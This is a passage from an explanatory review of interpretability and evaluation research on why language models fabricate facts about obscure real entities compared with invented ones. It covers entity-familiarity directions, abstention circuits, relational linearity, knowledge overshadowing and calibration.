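x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, a₁ and a₂ are weights that change with the text, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the number of weights above zero, so only a few directions are active at a time. Researchers then read the passages in which a direction is most active and give it a label, such as "unknown entity", based on their interpretation of those passages.

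A direction may be active when a model abstains without causing the abstention. To test whether it is a cause, researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations, changing x to x + αd, and then let it finish its answer. If this changes whether the model abstains, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the direction plays some causal role.

### Known and unknown entities in small models

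In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied both tools to Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They took about 34,700 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked each model for their attributes, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Every entity came from Wikidata, so the unknown ones were real things the model knew little or nothing about, not fictional ones.

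For each direction in the dictionary, they calculated the share of known entities on which it was active minus the share of unknown ones, and then the reverse. They kept the known-entity direction and the unknown-entity direction that worked best across all four types of entity. The best directions were in the middle layers.

The unknown-entity direction in Gemma 2 2B was found with obscure real entities, but it is also active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and on two invented titles, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that abstention on rare concepts rises and falls with abstention on invented ones, although a few examples can't show that the direction responds equally to obscure and invented entities.

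The signal often fails. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on 283 songs released after the models' training data ends, so the data should contain no facts about them. The unknown-entity direction was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama. The known-entity direction was active on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. A few titles could have appeared in the training data anyway, so some of these apparent errors may be correct.

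Ferrando and colleagues compared the directions' activity on ordinary web text with the probability that the models gave each token, and found correlations of at most 0.07. This suggests that the directions don't only register how predictable a word is, as "Submarine" is after "Yellow" in a sentence about the Beatles.

Steering then showed that the signal for unfamiliarity can cause abstention. Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B along the unknown-entity direction made it abstain on almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced abstention. Gemma 2 9B and Llama showed similar but weaker effects.

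The steering push was about twice as large as the model's internal state, well outside normal operation, and its effect was erratic. Without it, Gemma 2 2B gave Berlin as the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst. With a moderate push, it replied that it had no access to such information. With a stronger push, it sometimes said it couldn't find him and sometimes called him a professional soccer player, although all the players in the dataset play basketball.

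The hypothesis about partial knowledge depends on the opposite effect, for which the evidence is much weaker. Adding the known-entity direction to questions about unknown entities reduced abstention only slightly in Gemma 2 2B. It did not reduce abstention in Llama, even though Llama had initially declined many of these questions and so could have declined far fewer. It did work in individual cases. For example, Gemma declined a question about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the researchers steered it toward familiarity.

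Ferrando and colleagues also tested how the two directions affect recall. Attention heads are parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another. In Gemma 2 2B, certain heads in the later layers retrieve facts associated with a name. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, they promote words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors". These heads draw more on known names than on unknown ones. Pushing the model toward unfamiliarity made these heads draw less on a known name, and pushing it toward familiarity made them draw more on an unknown one. Familiarity could therefore make an answer more likely both by weakening abstention and by strengthening retrieval of whatever the model associates with the name.

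### The entities that the experiment left out

Ferrando and colleagues kept entities for which the model got at least two attributes right or all of them wrong, and discarded those for which it got exactly one right. The discarded entities were about the clearest cases of partial knowledge. For example, they dropped a film if the model correctly named its director but got its screenwriter, release date, genre, running time and cast wrong.

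This was reasonable because some attributes are easy to guess. A model that answers "drama" for every film will sometimes be right, so a single correct attribute is weak evidence that it knows anything about the film. Leaving these cases out gives a cleaner contrast between the two groups, but the experiment then can't show whether a partly known film registers as familiar, unfamiliar or neither.

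The known group included some partly known films, because a film needed only two correct attributes out of six to count as known. A model could know such a film's director and year but not its cast. The known-entity direction is active on many of these films, which supports the idea that familiarity doesn't require complete knowledge. However, the steering experiments didn't compare questions about facts the model knew with questions about facts it didn't know.

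Another of their experiments comes closer to that comparison. They searched for directions whose activity, just before the chat models began answering a question, differed between right and wrong answers. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, the best direction had an AUROC of 73.2%, which means it was more active before a randomly chosen wrong answer than before a randomly chosen right one about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the same direction is active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation.

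So there was some signal in the model that its answer would be wrong, and it answered anyway. This signal concerns the particular question, not just the name, so it is more relevant to partial knowledge than entity recognition is. But the result is a correlation, and it doesn't separate wrong answers about unknown entities from wrong answers about known ones.

### A default toward declining

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a fuller version of the hypothesis. As Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) summarise it in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, a circuit (a group of connected parts inside the model) favours declining to answer by default. Features that indicate a known entity suppress this circuit, so the model answers. If they suppress it when they shouldn't, the model hallucinates. Anthropic's researchers supported this account with interventions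 that caused both refusals and hallucinations.

Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper by a real researcher who is often in the news. On this account, the researcher's name would activate the known-entity features and suppress the circuit for declining. The model would then give a title whether or not it had learned any of the researcher's publications. It would be more likely to decline if the user asked about a less famous colleague whose papers it had learned equally poorly.

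Anthropic's account differs in emphasis from Ferrando and colleagues' results. If a model declines by default, it doesn't have to detect that a name is invented, because it will decline unless the name seems familiar. In Gemma and Llama, Ferrando and colleagues found a separate direction for unfamiliar names, and pushing along it had a stronger effect than pushing toward familiarity. The two descriptions may fit different models, or the unknown-entity direction may be part of a default like the one Anthropic describes. Familiarity may also suppress the default through many features at once, in which case pushing along a single known-entity direction would do little.

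### Matched questions about real and fictional subjects

Itai and colleagues compared questions about real things with copies in which a language model had swapped in a fictional entity of the same type. In their example, "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" becomes "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?" They averaged the internal state of Qwen3-4B over 64 questions about fictional entities and subtracted its average over the 64 about real ones. They call the difference an abstention direction.

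Adding this direction in the middle layers made the model abstain more on 128 new questions about fictional entities, and subtracting it made the model abstain less. Random directions had no effect. Adding this direction also made the model abstain more on questions about real entities, so it at least partly controls abstention in general. A direction computed from two separately collected sets of questions had a smaller effect, which suggests that such sets differ in ways unrelated to whether the subject exists.

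The researchers also built directions for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests, and measured the overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the most effective directions, the one for fictional subjects had a similarity of 0.16 with the one for ambiguity and 0.19 with the one for harm. These small overlaps still affected the model's answers. One question asked who plays Susie Trenton in "When We First Met", a real film with no such character. At first the model wrote in its reasoning that it didn't recall anyone by that name. After the researchers subtracted the direction for *harmful* requests, it claimed that Emily Lacey had played her.

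That question is close to a case of partial knowledge, since it puts an invented character in a real film. Steering that weakens refusal of harmful requests made the model fabricate a cast member, so a fabrication under steering isn't necessarily evidence about entity recognition.

Like Ferrando and colleagues' experiment, the study has no separate group for partly known real entities. It compares questions about real entities with questions about fictional ones. The grading model recorded only whether each response was an abstention, so the rates don't show how many answers about real entities were right.

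### An early push to answer and a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer without reference to names. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", and defined a margin:

margin = highest score of any other token − highest score of any abstaining token

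The margin is the score of the best ordinary opening minus the score of "Unfortunately", so scores of 21 and 18 give a margin of 3. A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and a negative one means it is about to abstain. The sign of the margin matched what the model then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On average, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions. The share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Results also differed greatly between the three datasets that supplied the questions. The averages below were calculated from the published figures for each model. The last column gives the AUROC, which is the chance that a random answerable question has a higher margin than a random unanswerable one.

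| Why the question is unanswerable | Unanswerable questions where the margin favours answering | Answerable questions where it favours abstaining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No definitive answer exists | 33% | 24% | 0.79 |
| The passage supplied doesn't contain the answer | 39% | 22% | 0.79 |
| One of the supporting documents is missing | 10% | 42% | 0.86 |

The rate of unsupported answers is the lowest of the three datasets when the model has all but one of the documents it needs. The hypothesis might lead us to expect the highest rate there, because the model's position is rather like partial knowledge. Part of the reason for the low rate is that models had a general tendency to abstain on these questions. The questions need several steps of reasoning, and the margin favoured abstaining on 42% of them even when every document was present. This tendency can't be the whole explanation,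 because the margin also separated answerable from unanswerable questions better here than in the other datasets.

We can learn little from the comparison about facts that a model half-knows from its weights. Unlike a missing fact about a little-cited paper, a missing document leaves a gap in the text the model is given. Şenol and colleagues also found almost no correlation between models' scores on document questions and their scores on other kinds, which is another reason not to generalise from one to the other.

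Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from the model's attention heads and its MLP sublayers, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, both on questions that models wrongly answered and on those they rightly declined. After that, the running total fell sharply on the declined questions. On the wrongly answered ones, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to produce an abstention.

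These models lean toward answering until late in the process, which looks like the reverse of Anthropic's account. But many of the questions contain no unfamiliar name, so a default of declining questions about unknown names might never apply. A question about an unsolved medical problem, for example, can consist entirely of familiar words.

To find which components matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each candidate component and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards open, and separately towards shut, and noted which ones resisted. The components whose gates resisted, between 2% and 12% of each model's total, make up what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit. It labels some of them "commitment-promoting" and the rest "abstention-promoting".

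These labels can mislead because a component counts as commitment-promoting if it adds more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A component that did nothing on answerable questions and pushed strongly toward abstention on unanswerable ones would therefore be labelled commitment-promoting, even though it is a good abstention signal. This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues find counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way.

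Amplifying the components gave results that fit the labels better. Tripling the output of the abstention-promoting components cut wrong decisions to answer from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions, while multiplying it by 1,000 lowered the rate only to 26%. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by ten cut wrong decisions to abstain from 32% to 6% of answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the corrective signal is too weak by itself to guarantee abstention. The results with moderate amplification are more persuasive than the extreme ones, because no model normally runs with part of its internal state multiplied by 1,000.

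The models contain better information than they use. A small network that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the circuit's separate contributions made the right decision on 81% of questions, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and cut wrongful abstentions from 32% to 13%. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B answers yes when asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. A single component contributes 8.27 to a margin of 7.94, so without it the margin would have been slightly negative. The answer counts as wrong because the dataset lists the question as an open research problem. Many doctors would presumably call the answer reasonable, so some of the 27% may be less serious than they look.

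More importantly for the present question, Nguyen and colleagues exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their experiment does not cover a model that names the wrong authors for the little-cited paper.

### How much models can say about less familiar names

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured familiarity from models' answers. They asked 36 leading models what they knew about 4,685 people, software tools, papers and other entities. They gave each model a name and a short description, such as a mathematics professor's field and university, and told it to reply "unknown" if it didn't recognise the name. Their score for each entity, NameRank, is the share of models that stated at least one specific, correct fact that couldn't be inferred from the description.

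Li and Shi call this recognition, but it requires a model to supply a fact about the name. A name could produce an internal sign of familiarity in all 36 models and still score zero.

Fictional people and tools scored at most 0.02. Fictional papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess plausible contents. For example, a model could guess that "Seasonal Drift in Harbour Sediment Networks" reports measurements from more than one season. Working researchers averaged 0.40 and well-known machine-learning methods 0.92. Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored only 0.12, and the people listed as authors on GPT-5's system card, OpenAI's report on that model, scored 0.09.

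The last two groups are a useful test of the hypothesis because they pair something very familiar with an obscure person. Li and Shi report that models usually answer "unknown" about the medallists rather than inventing biographies. This is some evidence against a crude version of the hypothesis, in which any familiar word in the question is enough to make a model guess. It is weaker evidence against the version about familiar *names*, because few models seem to know the medallists' names at all. The prompt also invited models to say "unknown" and didn't ask for any particular detail. Jung and Gonen's results suggest that a more specific question would have drawn more fabrications.

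NameRank itself can't show how abstention changes as names become less familiar, because an honest "unknown" and a false biography both score zero. A falling score shows that models have fewer facts to offer, but not whether they abstain or fabricate.

Li and Shi also asked models to report on their own knowledge. They conclude that this introspection "reads a corpus prior, not its own knowledge". In other words, a model's claim to know a name reflects how prominent the name is likely to be in training text rather than what the model can recall. The hypothesis predicts this kind of mistake. Ferrando and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity. The model favoured "yes" even for entities whose attributes it had all got wrong, and pushing it toward familiarity slightly strengthened that preference.

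### Which steps have causal evidence

The hypothesis can explain a fabrication about the little-cited paper only if several things are true, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others.

| Step | Evidence from interventions | Models | Tested separately on partial knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names cause abstention | Strong: steering raised abstention, and removing the direction lowered it | Gemma 2 2B; weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | No |
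| Familiar names suppress abstention | Mixed: a slight effect in Gemma 2 2B and none in Llama 3.1 8B, but Anthropic's interventions caused hallucinations | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's model | No |
| A direction separating fictional from real subjects controls abstention | Good: adding it raised abstention, and subtracting it lowered abstention | Mainly Qwen3-4B | No |
| A late signal to abstain fails to overcome an early push to answer | Moderate: amplification supports it, but the component labels are doubtful | Ten open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Only with a document missing from the prompt |

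Nobody has shown by intervention that recognising a partly known name stops a model from abstaining when asked for a fact it doesn't know. People infer this from two results: familiarity signals appear on entities the model doesn't fully know, and artificially increasing familiarity makes some models fabricate. The inference is reasonable and would explain why Fan and colleagues saw more hallucination on niche papers than on invented ones, but it relies on the second step in the table, where the results conflict. Apart from Anthropic's, the models in the table are also small compared with the ones most people use.

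The films that Ferrando and colleagues discarded could be used to test directly whether familiarity with a name causes fabrication. A researcher could take a film whose director the model knows, ask who wrote the screenplay, and see whether the known-entity direction is active when the model makes up a name. The researcher could then weaken that direction and ask about both the director and the screenwriter. If the model now declined to name the screenwriter but still named the right director, familiarity would be a cause of the fabrication, and its effect could be reduced without losing what the model does know. If the model declined both questions, the direction would look more like a general control on answering.

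## Where the invented detail comes from

Recognising a name may explain why a model answers at all, but not why it gives a particular answer. Suppose Inês Tavorim, a coastal scientist at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, wrote the little-cited sediment paper. (She is made up, but she stands for a real person with a dozen papers and no Wikipedia page.) A user asks a model where she works, and it replies "Delft University of Technology".

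The model might say "Delft" because the question calls for a university and Delft is a famous one in her field. It might have seen Delft next to her name on a paper she wrote with somebody there. Or it might have learned that she works in Aveiro but still answer "Delft" because it has seen so many other coastal researchers there. The last two explanations can't apply to an invented scientist, who has no co-authors and no true employer. The more a model's errors come from the first, the better invented names can stand in for obscure real ones.

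### The relation asked about

The question "What country is Tedoso Hall in?" has a subject, Tedoso Hall, and a relation, the link between a landmark and its country. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* that for some relations, a model has a general rule that turns almost any subject into a plausible answer. The rule would work even for a subject the model has never seen, such as Tedoso Hall, which doesn't exist.

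They test for such a rule with pairs of real things, such as a landmark and its country. Let *s* be the model's internal state at the landmark's name, in a middle layer, and *o* its state at the country's name, in a late layer. For each relation, they fit one matrix W and one constant b to three quarters of the pairs, so that

ô = W s + b

comes as close as possible to *o*. They then measure how much the rule helps on the remaining quarter:

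Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

Landmarks and their countries score 0.94, which is the gain if the rule raises the cosine similarity between a landmark's state and its country's from 0.02 to 0.96. Companies and their chief executives score 0.62, presumably because a company's name gives little indication of who runs it. Lu and colleagues call relations with high scores more linear.

To test whether linear relations produce more fabrication, they built SyntHal, which has 15 relations and 200 invented subjects for each. The names combine parts from fixed lists, as in the company "Dalete Systems" and the star "Bolo-03459". Another model labels each response as a refusal or a hallucination, counting even a hedged guess as a hallucination. The table gives the correlation between a relation's linearity and its hallucination rate under the main instruction, which asks for a short phrase.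 It also gives the average hallucination rate, as a percentage of all responses, under three instructions.

| Model | Correlation with linearity | "Answer with a single short phrase" | No instruction | Told to say "I don't know" if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.60 | 87.1 | 27.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.66 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 48.0 | 26.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

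The correlation is positive for all four models, and also for a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters (0.58). But the instruction affects hallucination far more than the relation does. When the prompt offers "I don't know" as an answer, the models hallucinate so rarely that linearity has little variation to predict.

The correlation could also have a simpler explanation. There are only a few continents, so a model can easily guess which one a landmark is on, whereas a company's chief executive could be almost anybody. Lu and colleagues checked this by counting how many different answers each relation has among real pairs, giving less weight to rare ones. This count and the differences between models together explain about 61% of the variation in hallucination rates. Adding linearity raises the figure to about 65%, but the improvement isn't statistically significant. The correlation with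 linearity does remain under five other controls of this kind, but with only 15 relations it is hard to separate the effect of a general rule from that of a short list of likely answers.

The results only partly carry over to real subjects. Lu and colleagues collected 13,960 answers about real subjects that differed from the recorded answer, and judged 81% of them plausible for the relation, such as a country when the question asked for one. The more linear the relation, the more often the wrong answers were plausible, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. For less linear relations, the models more often made up a name that belongs to nobody. One model gave the violinist Yehudi Menuhin's father as "Salomon Menuhin", and no publicly known person has that name.

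However, when models attempted questions about real subjects, they also answered a higher share correctly if the relation was linear. So models may be fairly reliable about real subjects on the same relations where they tend to fabricate about invented ones. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether linearity predicts how often models decline questions about real subjects, because a refusal there could have several causes. We therefore can't tell from SyntHal which questions about obscure real people are most likely to produce fabrications.

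None of the 15 relations is a person's employer. The closest is the university a person attended, which also has a university as its answer. On this account, the relation would explain why the model names a university for Tavorim rather than, say, a shipping company, but not why it chose Delft.

### Popular answers and associated ones

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) looked at which wrong answers models choose. They asked six models, including GPT-3.5 and several open models, who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of directors, performers and cities by how many language editions of Wikipedia cover them. They also counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the answer and the subject of the question.

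Depending on the dataset, 40% to 70% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer, and 20% to 40% appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. When a model gets a film's director wrong, it might give a more famous director, or it might give the film's producer, whose name often appears with the film's.

The popularity figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model picked a director at random from the right answers to the other questions, its pick would be more popular than the right director about half the time. On films, GPT-3.5's wrong answers tended to be less popular than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions compared with 21.

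The bias toward popular answers is much clearer for birthplaces. GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces had a median of 186 editions, compared with 75 for the right ones. For the other models, 69% to 79% of wrong birthplaces were more popular than the true one. GPT-3.5 also reused cities, giving about 13 different answers per 100 errors, compared with about 80 for films and songs. But this may just be sensible guessing, because many players come from big cities. A model could make the same guess about a player who doesn't exist.

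Association with the subject is different, because a subject needs some presence in the training data before anything can be associated with it. This seems to account for fewer errors. For the five open models, only 5% to 16% of the wrong answers about films and songs appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For four of the six models, at least half of the wrong directors had no recorded appearance alongside the film in any Wikipedia article. Wikipedia is only a stand-in for the training data, though, and Ni and colleagues note that their findings are correlations. (They also find that models tend to be more confident in wrong answers that are popular or strongly associated with the subject.)

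Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the role of association by intervening inside two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each model 12,293 unfinished sentences about real subjects, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model might complete this with "Chicago", a city it strongly associates with Obama, and complete the same sentence about the obscure Brenda Johnston with "Portland", which has no particular connection to her.

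They separated these two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence, where the model produces its answer. If this changed the model's predictions more than it did on average for correct answers, they called the error associated, and otherwise unassociated. In Llama 3, 1,406 errors were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The mix depended on the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. The figures below are percentages of all Llama 3's answers in each group.

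| Popularity of the subject | Right | Associated error | Unassociated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 1 | 94 |
| Highest | 52 | 14 | 34 |

By these figures, about 1% of errors on the least popular subjects were associated, compared with 29% on the most popular. So when a model gets a fact about an obscure real person wrong, the name usually contributes little to the answer, much as one would expect for an invented person.

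The threshold probably exaggerates this, because it is an average. Many correct answers must fall below it too, even though they presumably depend on the subject's name. An error labelled unassociated may therefore still depend partly on the name. The models also had to complete a sentence and had no option to decline, so the 94% includes guesses that a chat model might not make.

Tavorim has no Wikipedia page, which puts her near the obscure end of a scale based on page views. By that measure, "Delft" is more likely to have come from the words "coastal scientist" than from her joint paper. But page views are a poor guide to how well known a researcher is, because a scientist with no Wikipedia page can still appear in hundreds of reference lists.

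### Competition from better-learned facts

A model can also give a wrong detail even when it has learned the right one. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how a common fact can displace a rarer one that shares most of its wording. In one example, DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures" and named Kaplan, who wrote a different, better-known paper on scaling laws.

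In one of their training sets, five questions about where an event took place have the answer "Dubai", and a sixth, about a different event, has the answer "Istanbul". All six begin with the same words. Overshadowing occurs if the model answers "Dubai" to the sixth question as well. The relative hallucination rate is

R = (share of rare-fact questions that get the common answer) / (share of common-fact questions that get the common answer)

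Suppose the model outputs "Dubai" for 90% of the Dubai events and 45% of the Istanbul events. R is then 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5. Dividing by 0.90 adjusts for how well the model learned the common answer.

Zhang and colleagues relate R to three variables:

- **Popularity, P**, is the number of training examples with the common answer divided by the number with the rare one. In the Dubai set, P is 5.
- **Length, L**, is the length of the shared and distinctive words together, divided by the length of the distinctive words alone. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", they count "singer" as the one distinctive word out of seven, so L is 7.
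- **Size, S**, is the number of parameters in the model.

They trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens, changing one variable at a time. P ranged from 2 to 100 and L from 1 to 100. In each case, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the variable:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

Here α sets how steeply the rate rises, and P_c is the ratio at which the predicted rate is zero. Doubling P from 5 to 10 adds as much to R as doubling it from 50 to 100. The rate can't keep rising this way forever, since a model can't give the common answer more than 100% of the time. The formulas for L and S have the same form with their own constants.

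Random tokens let the researchers control how often each fact appears, but they are far from ordinary text. So Zhang and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict the results of training existing models on artificial facts written in English, on subjects such as times, places and negation. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, equivalent to predicting 46% when the true figure is 50%. This is good evidence that the pattern extends beyond random tokens, but it doesn't give a rate for any real question, because nobody can count all the ways ordinary text expresses a fact.

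The model often retains the rarer fact. Zhang and colleagues' method hides one word of a question at a time, compares the model's predictions with and without that word, and strengthens whatever the word contributed. On questions about when events took place, it raised the share of Llama 2 7B's answers that were exactly right from 41.4% to 65.0%, with no further training.

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found something similar in newer models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek families. They wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked which scientist matched. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight configurations. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

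Hu and colleagues explain these errors by how often each association appears in training data, and offer a proof that a model can favor the more frequent one. But the proof assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change how the model weighs the two candidates, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiment does show that models can fail to use facts they have learned, though it is less clear that frequency is the reason.

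Researchers also disagree somewhat about the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues find that overshadowing increases with size, and *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) likewise argues that larger models generalise a dominant fact faster. Ni and colleagues' results for films show no trend with size. The wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 56%, 48% and 55% of errors for Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The studies measure different things, since a wrong answer can be popular without having displaced a fact that the model learned.

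Suppose the training data contain 50 statements that place coastal scientists at Delft and two that place Tavorim in Aveiro, so P is 25. "Where does the coastal scientist Inês Tavorim work?" has eight words, two of them distinctive, so L is 4 if we count words rather than tokens. If the user adds 24 words about coastal research in general, L rises to 16, and the law predicts that "Delft" becomes more likely. A description that mentioned a Portuguese estuary might make "Delft" less likely, because those words would point toward the right answer.

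### The same question about an invented scientist

Now suppose the user asks where the coastal scientist Edda Korvalin works, and she doesn't exist. The model could easily say "Delft" again, but there are fewer ways for it to arrive at that answer.

| What supplies "Delft" | Tavorim, who is real | Korvalin, who is invented |
|---|---|---|
| The relation | The question calls for a university | The same |
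| Popularity | Delft is well known in coastal research | The same |
| Association with the subject | Tavorim wrote a paper with somebody at Delft | Nothing, except what parts of the name suggest |
| A competing fact | Statements about Delft outweigh the few that place her in Aveiro | There is no true employer to outweigh |

The exception in the third row can matter. When Lu and colleagues asked which company developed the iISO flash shoe, a real fitting for attaching a flash to a camera, one model answered "Nike", presumably because of the word "shoe". A model could give the same answer about an invented product with "shoe" in its name, just as it might place Korvalin at a Scandinavian university because her name sounds Scandinavian.

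The last row is also less clear-cut than it looks. With no statements about Korvalin's employer, P would be 50 divided by zero, so the law doesn't apply to her. But the 50 statements about Delft in the training data can still supply the answer. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example. They asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. For this example, they counted 431 mentions of the dominant group in the training data and none of the other.

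An invented name can therefore reproduce errors that come from the relation or from a popular answer, but not errors that depend on what the model has learned about a particular person. If Cheang and colleagues are right about the least-known subjects, most errors about someone like Tavorim are of the first kind, and invented names would be a fair test of how models answer questions about her. They would be a worse test for a scientist with a few hundred citations and several well-known collaborators. A researcher could check by asking about Tavorim and then replacing her name with several invented ones. If the model answered "Delft" equally often for all of them, her name would not be influencing that answer.

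### Whether the errors are harder to notice

Errors that draw on real associations are harder to detect automatically. Cheang and colleagues tested several detectors on Llama 3 that used either the model's internal state or its confidence. The detectors separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 when the errors didn't draw on real associations, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when they did, where 0.5 is chance. The model's internal state when it generates the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago is much like its state when it generates the correct claim that he studied there.

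Training the model to decline had a similarly uneven effect. Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse the questions it had got wrong and answer the ones it had got right. It learned to refuse 82% of the questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated ones. This suggests that training on invented names would do little to reduce associated errors, though they didn't test invented names.

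None of these studies asked people to spot the errors. Errors about real subjects could plausibly be harder to notice. Someone who searches for Tavorim and Delft together will find the joint paper and may take it as confirmation, while someone who searches for Korvalin will find nobody. But Tavorim's page on her department's website names her employer, so a reader who looks her up can discover the mistake and find the right answer.

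## Confidence in half-known facts and the incentive to guess

Suppose a model has learned that Inês Tavorim was born in the 1950s, but not in which year. If it picks a year from that decade, it has about a 1 in 10 chance of being right. It has no chance of giving a correct birth year for Edda Korvalin, who doesn't exist. Partial knowledge can therefore make guessing worthwhile. Whether a model should guess depends on its chance of being right, how well it can judge that chance, and how bad a wrong answer would be.

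### What calibration measures

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The standard definition comes from a 1982 paper by the statistician A. P. Dawid about weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability *t*, it rains on about a share *t* of the days with a forecast of *t*. For a model's answers, this becomes

share right among answers given with confidence q = q, for every q

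Here is a made-up model that states its confidence in 400 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% | 15 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 6 | 12% | 2 |

The model is calibrated at 30%, almost calibrated at 10%, and overconfident at 90%. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers at each confidence level. Here it is (200 × 15 + 100 × 5 + 50 × 0 + 50 × 2) / 400, or 9 points.

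A model's confidence can be stated, as when it writes "I'm 80% sure", or internal, as in the probability it gives to the tokens of its answer. The two can disagree, and training can change them. OpenAI found that GPT-4's internal confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) is an earlier, often cited source for the view that pretrained models are roughly calibrated.

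A well-calibrated model can still fabricate. A model could make up every answer, give each 0% confidence, and have a calibration error of zero. It could also answer everything correctly with 0% confidence and have the highest possible calibration error.

### What invented names leave untested

If every question were about an invented person, every accuracy in the table would be zero, so the only calibrated confidence would be 0%. Questions about invented people can test whether a model's confidence falls when it has no information about the person, but not whether 30% confidence in one answer and 90% in another are well calibrated.

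When a model has partial knowledge, its chance of being right can fall anywhere on the rest of the scale. It might have a 10% chance of giving Tavorim's birth year correctly, a 40% chance of naming her employer, because few Portuguese universities do much coastal research, and a 95% chance of stating her field correctly. A model that gave 0% confidence to any claim about Korvalin and 95% to all three claims about Tavorim would do perfectly on a test with invented names but be badly overconfident about real people.

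A test with invented names can also overstate a model's overconfidence. Calibration is measured over a whole set of questions, and a model can't always distinguish real unfamiliar names from invented ones. Suppose it guesses birth years for 800 real people and 200 invented ones, all unfamiliar, and can't distinguish the two groups. If it gets 1 in 10 of the real ones right, 80 of its 1,000 guesses are correct, so a confidence of 8% in every guess is calibrated. A test on only the 200 invented people would show it to be overconfident by 8 points, although 8% was the right confidence given the information available to it.

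### Why error-free text can still produce errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the most developed argument linking calibration to fabrication. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The argument covers both pretraining and how people score models afterwards.

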